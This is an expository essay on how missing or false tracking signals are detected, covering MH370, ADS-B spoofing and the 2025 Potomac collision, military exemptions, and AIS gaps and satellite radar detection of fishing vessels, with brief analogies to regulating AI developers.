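Suppose a satellite is 42,164 kilometres from the earth's centre and an aircraft is 10 kilometres up. If the distance d between them is 37,800 kilometres, the angle between them at the earth's centre is about 43.6 degrees, so the aircraft is somewhere on a ring roughly 4,850 kilometres from the point below the satellite. An error of 100 microseconds in the delay would move the ring by about 20 kilometres. Some proposals for locating AI chips also use signal delay to put an upper limit on how far away a device can be.

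To estimate where along a ring the aircraft was, analysts used its range and speed, and small shifts in the frequency of its signals, which depend partly on its motion relative to the satellite. They concluded that MH370 had turned south after passing the northern tip of Sumatra and had flown on until it ran out of fuel west of Australia.

The frequencies were harder to interpret than the delays. *Definition of Underwater Search Areas* (2014), by the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, cautioned that small variations in frequency could significantly change the calculated path. In June 2014 the ATSB prioritized an area of about 60,000 square kilometres along the final arc. By October, further analysis had moved the priority area farther south.

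Two underwater searches, one covering more than 120,000 square kilometres and the other more than 112,000, had ended by May 2018 without finding the wreck. But debris supported the general conclusion that the aircraft had crashed in the Indian Ocean. Investigators used manufacturing records to confirm that a wing part that washed up on Réunion in July 2015 came from MH370, and they later confirmed two more pieces.

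Whoever diverted the aircraft may have silenced the systems meant for tracking without thinking of the satellite terminal, but the terminal's logs don't settle this. The connection failed sometime after 01:07 and returned at 02:25, most likely because the terminal lost power for 22 to 78 minutes. There is no sign that anyone logged it off from the cockpit. Somebody may have cut the power to silence the terminal and later restored it for another reason, or the interruption may have been incidental.

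Handshakes are still cooperative surveillance, because the terminal has to reply. They helped here because they continued after the ordinary position reports stopped. They may be less useful in future, since anyone who has read about MH370 knows that a satellite terminal can reveal an aircraft's distance from the satellite.

### Distress tracking after MH370

ICAO responded with the Global Aeronautical Distress and Safety System (GADSS), which also drew on the loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. Its first requirement was that airliners report their position at least every 15 minutes in normal flight. According to Aviation Week's *ICAO Postpones Distress Tracking Mandate*, the requirement took effect in November 2018, and most airliners already had satellite equipment that complied.

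More frequent reports help only if somebody acts when one is missing. MH370's equipment normally sent a report every 30 minutes, and the airline was supposed to contact the cockpit if more than 30 minutes passed without one. The report due at 01:37 never came. The ground station tried to deliver a message at 02:03 but got no acknowledgement, and the airline did not call the cockpit by satellite until 02:39.

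The stricter requirement, quoted in ICAO's *ADS Guidance*, is that an aircraft in distress must transmit at least once a minute, without relying on the crew, information from which its operator can determine its position. It applies to aeroplanes over 27,000 kilograms that received their first certificate of airworthiness on or after 1 January 2024. An aircraft of MH370's age, delivered in 2002, would be exempt.

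ICAO's definition of autonomous distress tracking, quoted on the reference page *Autonomous Distress Tracking (ADT)*, requires the system to withstand failures of the aircraft's electrical power, navigation and communications. That makes it much harder to disable than an ordinary transponder. According to ICAO's notes on the procedure, the system can start automatically or by the crew's action, and only the same means can stop it, so a pilot could not simply cancel an automatic alert.

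But the crew may still be able to disable the equipment. *AMC1 CAT.GEN.MPA.210 Location of an aircraft in distress*, guidance from the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, says airlines should have procedures for disabling the system's functions, to limit false alerts. It also says crews who deactivate or disable the system should inform air traffic services, which a hijacker would not do. The system is therefore better described as "tamper-resistant" than "tamper-proof".

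The system might also start late, because it transmits once it detects signs of distress, and a diverted airliner in steady flight might show none for hours. One of its main aims is to locate a crash site to within 6 nautical miles. That would probably have helped searchers find MH370, but the system might not have alerted anyone that the aircraft had turned back.

ICAO first set the deadline for 2021, then moved it to 2023, and in July 2022 moved it again to 1 January 2025. Aviation Today (2020) reported that a survey by the airlines' association IATA had found that no member state had yet enacted specific regulations on distress tracking.

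The standard is now in force, but implementation was incomplete in 2026. ICAO's *Asia/Pacific Regional Implementation for Autonomous Distress Tracking* (2026) reports survey answers from 17 administrations in the region. On average, they had completed 61% of a 25-item readiness list, up from 48% in the previous survey. Twelve had regulations for aircraft operators, but only eight had adopted procedures for responding to the signals. Malaysia reported completing 23 items.

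Those procedures matter because a signal does not automatically start a rescue. A US paper submitted to ICAO, *Autonomous Distress Tracking* (2024), says that a message shows only that an aircraft might be in distress, and does not count as an alert until something confirms it. A shared database can notify the airline, air traffic controllers and rescue centres at once. Under the procedure, the airline then checks whether the emergency is real and tells controllers, who decide how serious it is and contact the rescue centre. On the night MH370 disappeared, the airline and the controllers accounted for most of the delay.

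Some states have also granted exemptions or told ICAO that they will do something different. IATA's *ICAO Global Aeronautical Distress & Safety System (GADSS) and Autonomous Distress Tracking* estimated that the number of non-compliant aircraft in service could peak at around 750 during 2025 because manufacturers were behind with the equipment. It considered satellite reception of ADS-B an acceptable substitute in the meantime.

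The United States told ICAO that it would rely on primary radar, secondary radar and ADS-B, including ADS-B received by satellite. These could work well for an aircraft whose transponder keeps transmitting until the crash. They would be a poor substitute in a case like that of MH370, which disappeared from Vietnamese ADS-B and secondary radar displays at the same time and later flew far beyond the range of any primary radar known to have detected it.

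## False aircraft positions, exempt aircraft and the radar kept as a backup

MH370 and three of the four airliners hijacked in 2001 were hard to follow because their transponders stopped transmitting. A transponder that keeps working but broadcasts a false position creates a different problem for controllers. This problem became more important on 1 January 2020, when the requirement to broadcast ADS-B in the FAA's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance—Broadcast (ADS–B) Out Performance Requirements* (2010) took effect. "ADS-B Out" is the broadcasting equipment, and "ADS-B In" is optional receiving equipment that shows pilots the aircraft around them.

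### Messages that anyone can send

Aircraft still send ADS-B messages without encryption or authentication, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026). A receiver can check that a message is in the right format, but not that it came from the aircraft named in it, so somebody with a suitable transmitter can invent an aircraft or change the details reported for a real one.

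Security researchers showed this with working equipment more than a decade ago. In *Ghost in the Air(Traffic)*, a Black Hat conference paper, Costin and Francillon (2012) reported that their attacks, which ranged from eavesdropping to jamming and injecting messages, were "easy and practically feasible" for a moderately sophisticated attacker. Later work distinguished three effects on a controller's screen: an aircraft that does not exist, a real aircraft in the wrong place, and a real aircraft that disappears. *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (2025) points out that a disappearance is the easiest to notice because it leaves a gap in the track, unlike an invented or altered message.

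These experiments showed that receivers accept false messages, but did not show that controllers would act on them, since controllers also have radar, radio contact and flight plans. In *On Perception and Reality in Wireless Air Traffic Communications Security* (2016), Strohmeier, Schäfer and colleagues judged more than a dozen wireless technologies used in aviation to be insecure in concept, because security was never part of their design. But they also found that many people in aviation had paid little attention to some of the demonstrated attacks.

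To detect false positions, the FAA compares ADS-B data with primary and secondary radar tracks. *Homeland Defense* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, attributes this account to FAA officials. An invented aircraft would produce no radar echo and would not reply to a secondary radar's query. The check works only where radar covers the reported position, so removing the radars would weaken this protection.

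Engineers have also proposed adding signatures to the messages. *Toward Realization of Low-Altitude Economy Networks* (2025) describes a scheme with short signatures, designed to suit the small data capacity of an ADS-B message, but cautions that encryption and authentication cannot deal with every threat. A valid signature would show which transponder sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but the position could still be false, because the transponder would sign whatever position the aircraft's navigation receiver supplied.

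### Honest aircraft with false positions

False signals can deceive that receiver. Signals from navigation satellites are weak and have a predictable structure, so a transmitter can imitate them or rebroadcast real ones with a delay. The receiver then calculates a wrong position, sometimes without detecting anything unusual. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) reports that in recent incidents false signals have misled the flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along its route.

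*GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) reports that these attacks on aircraft are increasing and links several of them to political tensions in Europe. During an attack, pilots may act on a wrong position or on false warnings about where they are.

A deceived crew may also steer by the false position. If the autopilot steers to keep the false position on the planned route, the real aircraft moves off the route while its broadcast track looks normal. Neither the crew nor a controller who sees only ADS-B then has a reason to call the other.

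Radar can reveal a false position, but not who is responsible for it. Checking other aircraft in the area can help show who is, because a transmitter strong enough to mislead one aircraft's receiver will often affect those on nearby aircraft.

| Cause of the false position | What radar shows | Other aircraft nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Someone on the ground invents an aircraft | Nothing at the reported position | Positions usually correct |
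| An operator deliberately sends a false position | The real aircraft, somewhere else | Positions usually correct |
| False satellite signals mislead the aircraft | The real aircraft, somewhere else | Often wrong as well |
| The aircraft's own receiver is faulty | The real aircraft, somewhere else | Positions usually correct |

An investigator cannot tell from these observations whether an operator is dishonest or has a faulty receiver. That would require examining the equipment, or finding that the errors happened repeatedly when the operator had something to gain from them. A regulator deciding whether to punish someone needs to know the cause, but a controller who only wants to prevent a collision does not, because in either case the controller should use the measured position and warn the crew.

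Better receivers would help honest crews detect false GPS signals. The 2025 paper on detecting GPS spoofing describes a method that checks for an unnatural symmetry in the strengths of the signals a receiver measures, and it needs no special antenna or extra hardware. But the method warns the crew, and a crew that is deliberately sending a false position already knows it is false and need not pass the warning on.

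### Locating a transmitter from arrival times

Where there is no radar, multilateration can test a reported position by comparing the signal's arrival times at several receivers.

Suppose receivers A and B are 100 kilometres apart and have synchronised clocks. An aircraft broadcasts a position equally far from both. If the position were correct, the signal would reach A and B at the same moment, but it reaches A 100 microseconds earlier. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so the transmitter must be about 30 kilometres nearer to A than to B, and the reported position is wrong.

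The receivers can also put a lower limit on the error in a reported position. Moving a transmitter by one kilometre changes its distance from each of two receivers by at most one kilometre, so it changes the difference between those distances by at most two. If the measured difference is 30 kilometres more or less than it would be at the reported position, the transmitter is at least 15 kilometres from that position.

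Two receivers are not enough to locate the transmitter exactly. If it is 30 kilometres nearer to receiver A than to receiver B, it could be on the straight line between them, 35 kilometres from A and 65 from B, or off to one side, 50 kilometres from A and 80 from B. On a flat map, all the points 30 kilometres nearer to A form a curve called a hyperbola. A third receiver provides another curve, and the transmitter is at a point where the curves cross.

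The clocks must be accurate. An error of one microsecond changes the calculated difference in distance by 300 metres, which moves the estimate by 150 metres on the line between the receivers and by more in most other places. A dishonest sender could also pass the two-receiver test by reporting a false position on the same curve as the real transmitter, though each additional receiver makes such a position harder to find.

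Amateurs have used this method to find military aircraft whose Mode S transponders did not broadcast a position. The FAA used to remove military flights from the data it gave to the public, and its officials told GAO that this had protected the flights until about 2012. By then hobbyists had linked their receivers together and could calculate the positions themselves. GAO staff tracked various kinds of military aircraft using publicly available information.

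The FAA (2010) planned to keep multilateration at selected airports after 2020 as a backup for ADS-B on the ground, and expected some of those airports to no longer need a primary radar for surface traffic. AIN's *Though Airlines Slow to Equip, FAA Plans for Future With ADS-B* (2017) described a layered backup that combined multilateration with several models of secondary radar. These systems can replace a false or missing satellite position, but only while the aircraft's transponder is working.

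### Military aircraft with permission not to broadcast

In 2008, before the ADS-B rule was final, the US Department of Defense objected to the FAA that outsiders could use the broadcasts to identify aircraft on sensitive missions, such as counter-terrorism flights and the transport of senior officials. The research organisation RAND noted in a 2015 study that the precise position of an F-22 stealth fighter is officially secret, but an ADS-B transponder would broadcast it unencrypted. Anyone who recorded the messages over months could also work out a unit's routine.

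The department and others considered several remedies, including disguising the aircraft's identity, letting pilots switch the broadcasts off, and not installing the equipment on some fighters and bombers. GAO found in January 2018 that the two agencies had approved none of them, almost ten years after the first objection. The agencies signed an agreement that August. GAO later recorded that in 2019 the FAA exempted the department from the requirement to operate with ADS-B Out and trained controllers to handle the exempt aircraft.

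The exemption protected real secrets, but it also made a missing signal harder to interpret. A military helicopter that did not appear in the ADS-B data might have been on a sensitive mission, on an ordinary flight under a standing order not to transmit, or flying with broken equipment. A regulator who expects no signal from exempt aircraft is unlikely to check them for faults.

### The Potomac collision

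On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter that was not broadcasting ADS-B collided with an American Airlines regional jet over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

Salina Post's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026), an Associated Press story, says the system was not turned on because of security concerns, although the helicopter was only on a training flight. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found a more complicated explanation, which its chairwoman presented to a congressional committee in February 2026 in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026).

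The military considered the flight's route sensitive, so the helicopter was exempt. The brigade's procedures also told crews not to broadcast ADS-B on missions and not to change transponder modes in flight. But about eight minutes before the collision, the crew switched the transponder to Mode S, which should have started the ADS-B broadcasts. The NTSB thought they probably did this to make themselves visible before entering the busy airspace near the airport.

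The broadcasts did not start. The transponder's setting for unprompted ADS-B messages was off, and its time source was set incorrectly. Investigators found no ADS-B data from the helicopter after the Army installed the transponder in April 2023, so at least one of these settings had probably been wrong since then. A required check after installation should have found the problem. A badly soldered connection also made the transponder send the wrong 24-bit address, but this did not contribute to the collision.

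McKenny (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the board that the same battalion had seven other Black Hawks with no recent history of broadcasting ADS-B. The Army had not known about the problem on any of the eight. Any organisation with ADS-B records and a list of the helicopters could have noticed that these eight were missing from the records, but the Army did not regularly check that its transponders were working.

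The NTSB concluded that the missing broadcasts did not cause the collision. The backup was working: the helicopter's transponder was still answering secondary radar, so the controller had its position and speed. ADS-B would not have appreciably changed the timing of the warning on the controller's display, and the airliner had no ADS-B In equipment to receive a broadcast.

The collision mostly had other causes. A helicopter following the river's eastern bank at the maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below an airliner approaching the runway in use. This helicopter was above 200 feet, and its crew probably did not know, because permitted errors in its altimeter system could combine to make it read about 100 feet too low. The controller relied on the helicopter's crew to see and avoid the airliner. The crew said they had it in sight, but they were probably looking at a different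 aircraft.

The controller did receive an automatic conflict alert, and about six seconds later asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet. Such alerts were common at the airport. In the half-hour before the collision, one could be heard in the background of 18 of the controller's radio transmissions. Earlier research cited by Homendy estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts are nuisance alerts. Frequent false alarms can make people slower to respond to a real one, which is a risk to consider when designing checks on reported data.

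FAA data also showed 4,067 encounters between January 2018 and February 2025 in which airliners or other aeroplanes came within 1,000 feet of helicopters on the routes near the airport. In 348 of them, the distance was 500 feet or less. The FAA was supposed to review the helicopter routes every year, but could not produce documents showing that it had reviewed these.

The NTSB still wanted more broadcasting. In its simulation, ADS-B In would have warned the airliner's pilots 59 seconds before the collision, 40 seconds earlier than the alert they received, and would have indicated where to look. The board recommended that the armed forces inspect their transponders at least once a year to confirm that the settings and address are correct and that ADS-B is transmitting.

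Walsh (2026), in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, reports that on 7 December 2026 leaders of both chambers of Congress agreed on a bill to change the law, after months of negotiation over military aircraft. The bill would require aircraft that must broadcast ADS-B to carry equipment to receive it too by the end of 2031. The House and Senate still had to pass the final text.

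The bill would also narrow the military exemption. Routine flights, flights to maintain pilots' proficiency and flights carrying other federal officials would no longer qualify, but special mission aircraft would keep an exception. The FAA would have to review the exceptions every year. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) adds that GAO would compare use of the exemption before and after the change, and that other auditors would examine the FAA's oversight.

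A narrower exemption would make a missing broadcast more informative, because fewer aircraft would have a lawful reason not to transmit. But it would not have repaired the eight helicopters, whose crews could have obeyed the new rule, selected the correct mode and still broadcast nothing. The annual inspections that the NTSB recommended may therefore matter as much as the change in the law.

### Which radars the FAA kept

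ADS-B was supposed to save money by letting the FAA retire radars. Early planners recommended keeping about half of the secondary radar network as a backup. By 2017 the FAA was reconsidering, and it told GAO that it would keep all its primary radars, all its high-altitude secondary radars, and the low-altitude secondary radars around at least 30 of the busiest airports. The planned closures were therefore among the remaining low-altitude secondary radars.

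Citing aviation experts, Carey later reported in *FAA No Longer Expected To Retire Radars* that the FAA no longer expected to save money by retiring some radar installations.

Part of the reason was that NORAD, the air defence command, also relies on the FAA's radars to monitor air traffic. Its officials worried about jamming, technical failures and operators who switch off ADS-B. The FAA is chiefly responsible for keeping cooperating aircraft apart, and secondary radar is a good backup for that. Air defenders also need primary radar for cases like American 77.

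FAA officials said they would keep more radar than the FAA itself needed, to support NORAD. NORAD and defence officials were less sure. They pointed out that the FAA had not given them an updated plan for retiring radars since 2012, so they could not assess what they might lose. An agency that pays for a sensor mainly for someone else's benefit has a reason to cut it when money is short, even if its officials sincerely intend to keep it.

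Keeping radar as a backup eventually requires replacing old equipment. In July 2025 Congress provided $3 billion to replace radar systems in a budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. That money is part of the cost of continuing to check what aircraft report, fifteen years after the FAA adopted a rule intended to make those reports its main source of data.

### The balloon and the radar filters

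Even a primary radar in good condition can miss objects because of how its operators have set it. In late January 2023 a Chinese high-altitude balloon entered US airspace over Alaska, and a US fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. NORAD tracked that balloon, but its commander, General Glen VanHerck, acknowledged that it had failed to detect earlier ones.

VanHerck said at a press briefing on 12 February that NORAD's radars filter out echoes by speed, which can remove a drifting balloon along with the clutter. After the incident, operators adjusted the filters and began to see more small, slow objects. Between 10 and 12 February, fighters shot down three of them, over Alaska, the Yukon and Lake Huron.

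President Joe Biden said a few days later that the three were most likely balloons belonging to private companies, hobbyists or researchers. The new settings had made the radars better at finding objects without transponders. Most such objects are harmless, so NORAD had to choose between missing some intruders and sending fighters to intercept weather balloons.

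## Fishing vessels that switch off or never carry tracking devices

Too many vessels send no public tracking signal for coast guards to intercept them all, and many of these vessels are breaking no rule. *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2022) estimated that crews hid up to 6% of fishing vessel activity by disabling AIS. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) found that 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked. These figures can both be right, because the first is a share of vessel activity and the second is a share of vessels.

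### Telling a switched-off transponder from a lost signal

Welch and colleagues started with more than 3.7 billion AIS messages that fishing vessels sent between 2017 and 2019. Innocent causes of gaps in these messages include poor satellite reception, distance from shore receivers, interference between signals in crowded waters, and changes in the number of satellites overhead during the day.

The researchers therefore discarded gaps that poor reception could easily explain. They kept a gap only if it lasted at least 12 hours and occurred more than 50 nautical miles from shore, in an area where satellites could be expected to receive more than 10 positions a day from each vessel. They also required at least 14 positions from the ship itself in the 12 hours before the gap. If satellites received a ship's signals that well and then received none for at least 12 hours, somebody had probably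 switched off the transponder.

They chose this rule by testing several versions on labelled data from exactEarth, a satellite company. Of the gaps that the chosen rule flagged, 86% were deliberate. The researchers wanted to limit false accusations, so they scored each version with a measure that gives more weight to precision P, the share of flagged gaps that are deliberate, than to recall R, the share of deliberate gaps that the rule flags:

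F₀.₅ = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R).

The chosen rule scored 0.739. With a precision of 0.86, that implies a recall of about 0.47, so the rule probably missed around half of the deliberate gaps in the test data. If the test data were typical, about one in seven of the flagged gaps was innocent, but the rule missed many more deliberate gaps than it flagged innocent ones.

The rule flagged 55,368 gaps in the full dataset. More than 40% of the fishing vessels in the study waters had at least one. Together the gaps hid over 4.9 million hours, or 6.0% of the vessels' time at sea. Some gaps were very long, and counting at most two weeks of each reduces that share to 3.2%.

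*Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* attributes 11–16% of the fishing vessel activity that AIS misses in that region to deliberate disabling, and most of the rest to technical problems such as low satellite coverage.

### Where crews switch off, and why

Four areas accounted for more than 40% of the hidden hours: the waters next to Argentina's fishing zone (16%), the Northwest Pacific (13%), the waters next to West African zones (8%) and the sea near Alaska (3%). Illegal fishing is a known concern in all of these except Alaska, which has some of the most intensively managed fisheries in the world.

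To look for motives, Welch and colleagues trained a statistical model to distinguish places where fishing vessels were suspected of disabling their transponders from places where they fished with them on. The strongest predictor was the presence of loitering refrigerated cargo ships, which collect catch from fishing vessels at sea. This practice, called transshipment, saves fuel and time but can mix illegal catch with legal catch. Gaps in transmission were also common about 200 nautical miles from shore, where most exclusive economic zones end and coastal states no longer control fishing. Of the gaps beside a zone, more than 96% were beside a foreign one.

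Other patterns pointed to lawful motives. Trawlers tended to disappear from tracking in water rich in chlorophyll, a sign of good fishing, which suggests that their crews were hiding productive grounds from rivals. Tuna purse seiners, which surround schools of fish with a net, disappeared for up to 21% of their time, more than any other major type of vessel. The best predictor of their disappearances was nearness to pirate attacks.

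The model can show where crews switch off their AIS, but not why a particular crew did. The *Oyang 77* switched off its AIS nine times beside Argentina's zone before the Argentine coast guard caught it and it was charged with fishing there illegally. Another vessel switched off its own AIS but left a device on its fishing gear transmitting, which revealed a meeting with a refrigerated cargo ship. Both vessels were authorised to transship in the region, although the meeting looks suspicious.

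A ship that repeatedly disappears from tracking gives inspectors a better lead than one with a single gap. *Now you see them* (Adkins, 2026) describes research on more than 3,600 "dark journeys" off 23 West African countries over three years. Eleven ships accounted for 73% of them. The article doesn't make clear whether that is a share of all the journeys or only of the 1,058 by ships under flags of convenience (registered in a foreign country for economic or regulatory advantages). Stephen Pires, one of the criminologists who did the research, recommended boarding the 11 ships and asking for documents. If poor reception were the cause, other ships in the same waters should have disappeared about as often.

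### Counting ships by radar

A search for gaps in transmissions cannot find a ship that never transmitted. Paolo and colleagues looked for such ships in images taken between 2017 and 2021 by Sentinel-1, a pair of European radar satellites. Radar works at night and through cloud. The images covered just over 15% of the ocean, mostly near coasts, but that area contains more than 75% of industrial activity at sea. Together the satellites passed over a typical stretch of coastal water about once every six days.

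A ship usually reflects more radar energy than the water around it. The detection program compared each pixel with a surrounding ring of sea and flagged it if

x > μ + nσ,

where x is the pixel's brightness, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the brightness in the ring, and n is a threshold between 14 and 24, depending on the satellite and the date. For example, if the mean is 10 units, the standard deviation is 2 and n is 16, the program flags any pixel brighter than 42. Rough water is brighter and more variable, which raises the threshold and hides small boats. A neural network then removed false detections and estimated each ship's length.

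The researchers measured the detection rate using ships that had sent an AIS position within two minutes of an image and so should have appeared in it. The program found more than 95% of those over 50 metres long and around 80% of those between 25 and 50 metres, but the rate fell steeply below 25 metres. The test included only ships that were broadcasting AIS. The rate may be lower for ships that weren't, if more of them have wood or fibreglass hulls, which reflect less than metal.

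The researchers then matched the bright spots to AIS records. They used each ship's broadcasts before and after an image to calculate where it probably was when the satellite passed. They scored each possible match by multiplying the probability that the ship was at that spot, the chance that radar would detect it, and a factor for how well its known length fitted the radar estimate. They calculated that about 17 million AIS-equipped ships should have been detected across all the images, and set the minimum score to produce that many matches. This should make the total about right even if some individual matches are wrong. They counted any detected ship without a match as not publicly tracked.

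The images have a resolution of about 20 metres, which is too coarse to show nets. A second neural network therefore classified ships as fishing or non-fishing vessels using their length and 11 maps of their surroundings, including water depth, distance from port and the usual traffic. It was right for 90.5% of test vessels, whose types were known from AIS. Its accuracy for untracked ships is less certain because their types can't be checked against AIS. The researchers recalculated the results assuming that one-third, and then two-thirds, of vessels were fishing vessels, which produced the ranges of 72–76% for fishing vessels and 21–30% for transport and energy vessels.

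AIS data alone suggested that Europe and Asia had similar amounts of fishing, but 70% of the fishing vessels that radar detected were in Asia. Ships without AIS are concentrated in certain regions, so a map based on AIS distorts where fishing happens as well as leaving out some ships.

Sound recordings provide a small independent check. The University of Oxford's *Unseen but not unheard* describes how researchers fitted seabirds with audio recorders and GPS trackers. At least a third of the vessel detections from northern gannets, and more than one in ten from Balearic shearwaters, had no matching public signal. But the sample was only seven gannets and four shearwaters, according to 侯 (2026), in *海鸟做“侦探”，揪出未播报位置的渔船*, a Chinese news report. The researchers also did not separate large vessels from small ones. The recordings support the finding that AIS misses many vessels, but they cannot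 confirm the 75% figure.

### Why 6% and 75% do not conflict

Suppose that 100 fishing vessels large enough for radar to detect are at sea, and that 26 of them normally broadcast AIS with good reception while the other 74 never broadcast it.

If the 26 crews switch off their devices 6% of the time, an average of 1.56 of their vessels are not broadcasting at any moment (26 × 0.06). A researcher with only AIS data knows about those 26 vessels and finds that 6% of their activity is hidden. A radar image shows 100 vessels, and the researcher can match an average of only 24.44 of them to a broadcast, so 75.56% are untracked.

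| | AIS gaps | Radar compared with AIS |
|---|---|---|
| Vessels counted | 26 | 100 |
| Dark or untracked at a given moment | 1.56 | 75.56 |
| Share | 6% | About 76% |

In this example, switched-off devices account for only about 2% of the untracked vessels. Even if every crew with AIS kept it on, 74% of the fleet would remain untracked. To make most of the fleet visible, governments would have to require more vessels to carry the device.

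Welch and colleagues measured hours and looked only at waters more than 50 nautical miles from shore, while Paolo and colleagues counted vessels, most of them nearer the coast. Far from shore, 60–90% of fishing vessels use AIS, so the untracked share there should be much lower than 75%. The two studies' percentages therefore cannot be added together or used to estimate how common disabling is in coastal waters.

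A regulator of AI developers could make the same mistake by measuring the percentage of registered developers that fail to report. That percentage would leave out developers that never registered.

### Untracked does not mean illegal

Paolo and colleagues did not measure how much of the untracked fishing was illegal, so the 75% figure is not a measure of crime. The two are easy to confuse in an analysis published by allAfrica (2026), which cites the 72–76% immediately after stating that most illegal fishing is not caught. Some of the vessels counted as untracked may have been broadcasting, in areas where satellites receive AIS poorly or where governments restrict data from shore receivers.

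International rules exempt most fishing vessels from carrying AIS, and national rules vary with the vessel's size and flag. Crews can generally turn AIS off without penalty, according to Global Fishing Watch, and some rules expressly allow this in waters with many pirates. The crew's activities while the device is off may still be illegal.

Small boats are the least likely to be tracked. Vargas Poulsen (2026), in *Ask Global Fishing Watch*, puts the number of small fishing vessels at more than 2 million and notes that they rarely broadcast AIS. Sentinel-1 misses most vessels under 15 metres, so the 75% figure largely excludes these boats too. Global Fishing Watch is trying to find them in satellite photographs with 3-metre resolution, where a boat 5 to 10 metres long covers only a few pixels and looks much like a whitecap or a glint of sunlight.

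A missing signal is more suspicious in the European Union, where AIS is mandatory on fishing vessels over 15 metres. The University of Montpellier's *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored* reports that even in the EU, many industrial vessels in protected areas are untracked. But Paolo and colleagues' length estimates were typically off by about 22 metres across ships of all sizes, so a radar image alone may not show whether a particular boat was longer than 15 metres.

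### When radar confirmed compliance

Two papers in *Science* in July 2025 used satellite radar to look for industrial fishing in marine protected areas, and their results at first seem to disagree. Raynor, Orofino and colleagues (2025), in *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas*, found an average of one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres, about a ninth of the density in unprotected coastal waters. Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues (2025), in *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing*, detected industrial fishing in 47% of coastal protected areas.

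Beckwith explains in *Two studies reveal global patterns of industrial fishing across marine protected areas* that Raynor and colleagues' radar analysis covered 455 areas that completely ban industrial fishing. Seguin and colleagues covered 6,021 areas with many levels of protection. Some of these allow industrial fishing, and a vessel fishing in one of those that do may not be breaking any rule.

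Radar greatly strengthened the finding that fishing vessels comply with bans in strictly protected areas. AIS had already shown little fishing there, but poachers would probably not broadcast their positions. UC Santa Barbara's *Satellites show that strictly protected marine areas exclude industrial fishing* reports that AIS missed almost 90% of the fishing vessels that radar detected in the study.

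If AIS misses 90% of fishing vessels in a reserve, an absence of AIS signals is only about 1.1 times as likely when the reserve is empty as when a vessel is there (1 / 0.9). If radar misses 20% of the vessels present when the satellite passes, an empty radar image is 5 times as likely when the reserve is empty (1 / 0.2), ignoring false detections. Repeated empty images are stronger evidence that the reserve is empty, unless poachers know when the satellites pass.

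Radar also found vessels in 163 protected areas where AIS had shown none. But only seven areas had vessels on more than half of the days observed, so frequent violations were rare. The radar data revealed some hidden fishing but still supported the general conclusion that most of the bans were being respected.

Neither paper shows that the bans caused the low numbers. Jennifer Raynor acknowledges in *We tracked illegal fishing in marine protected areas* that governments may have put the bans where little fishing happened anyway. Seguin and colleagues found that the size and remoteness of an area predicted fishing better than its official category did. Whether the bans caused the low numbers matters to a government deciding where to create a reserve, but not to an inspector who only needs to know whether vessels are staying out.

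Seguin and colleagues also found that 67% of the vessels detected in protected areas were untracked, rising to 80% in the strictest category. The strictest category could still have fewer untracked vessels, since 8 out of 10 is a higher percentage than 67 out of 100 but a much smaller number. Crews that broadcast their positions have the most reason to stay out of closed areas, which would raise the untracked share among the vessels that enter.

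An area may also lose fish to vessels that never enter it. *Global impacts of drifting fish aggregating devices on marine protected areas* examines floating devices that attract fish and drift with the current. Using 88,359 drift tracks, it estimates that these devices may have entered 1,544 protected areas, which make up 53% of the global network by area. A crew might let a device drift through a reserve and catch the fish that follow it out. Radar would correctly show no vessel inside the reserve.

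### From a detection to an arrest

Satellite data can lead patrols to illegal vessels. In July 2026 a patrol boat intercepted three trawlers inside Gabon's Grand Sud Reserve, where industrial trawling is banned, after Global Fishing Watch analysts had used satellite data to work out where to look. None of the trawlers had a valid licence, allAfrica reports.

Patrols need recent information, because a ship can travel a long way between satellite passes. Wanjiku Chebet Kanjumba, the aerospace engineer who wrote the allAfrica analysis, helped design a system of 24 satellites for the Somali Basin, off East Africa. In orbits close to the Equator, they would pass over the area about every 1.1 hours, compared with 3.4 hours for the same number in polar orbits. The system would use radar to find ships over a wide area and sharper images to identify them. A 100-kilogram radar satellite can store only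 enough energy to take images for about 4.5 minutes per orbit.

Kanjumba estimates that the satellites would cost about $347 million over five years, a small sum next to the $11 billion or more that African economies lose to illegal fishing each year. The comparison overstates the satellites' value, because they would cover only one region and could prevent losses only if governments acted on the data. Kanjumba considers enforcement the harder problem, because it requires patrol boats, courts and neighbouring states willing to share the work.

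### Vessel monitoring systems

Many governments require fishing vessels to carry a separate device, called a vessel monitoring system or VMS, that reports to the authorities. Unlike AIS, VMS must stay on by law, and rival crews cannot receive its messages. When the American trawlers disappeared from AIS near Alaska, US authorities could still see them through VMS. Regulators may therefore still be tracking a vessel that is missing from the public data.

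Confidential reporting keeps a fishing vessel's position from competitors and pirates, which removes two of the lawful reasons for switching off its tracking device. An AI developer that won't publish its compute figures for commercial reasons might likewise agree to give them to a regulator in confidence.

But few others can check VMS data, because vessels report to the state where they are registered, and governments often restrict access tightly. Welch and colleagues thought it unlikely that authorities near the hot spots off Argentina and West Africa could see the VMS data of foreign fleets there. A coastal state may therefore have to rely on a distant government that has less to lose from illegal fishing in those waters.

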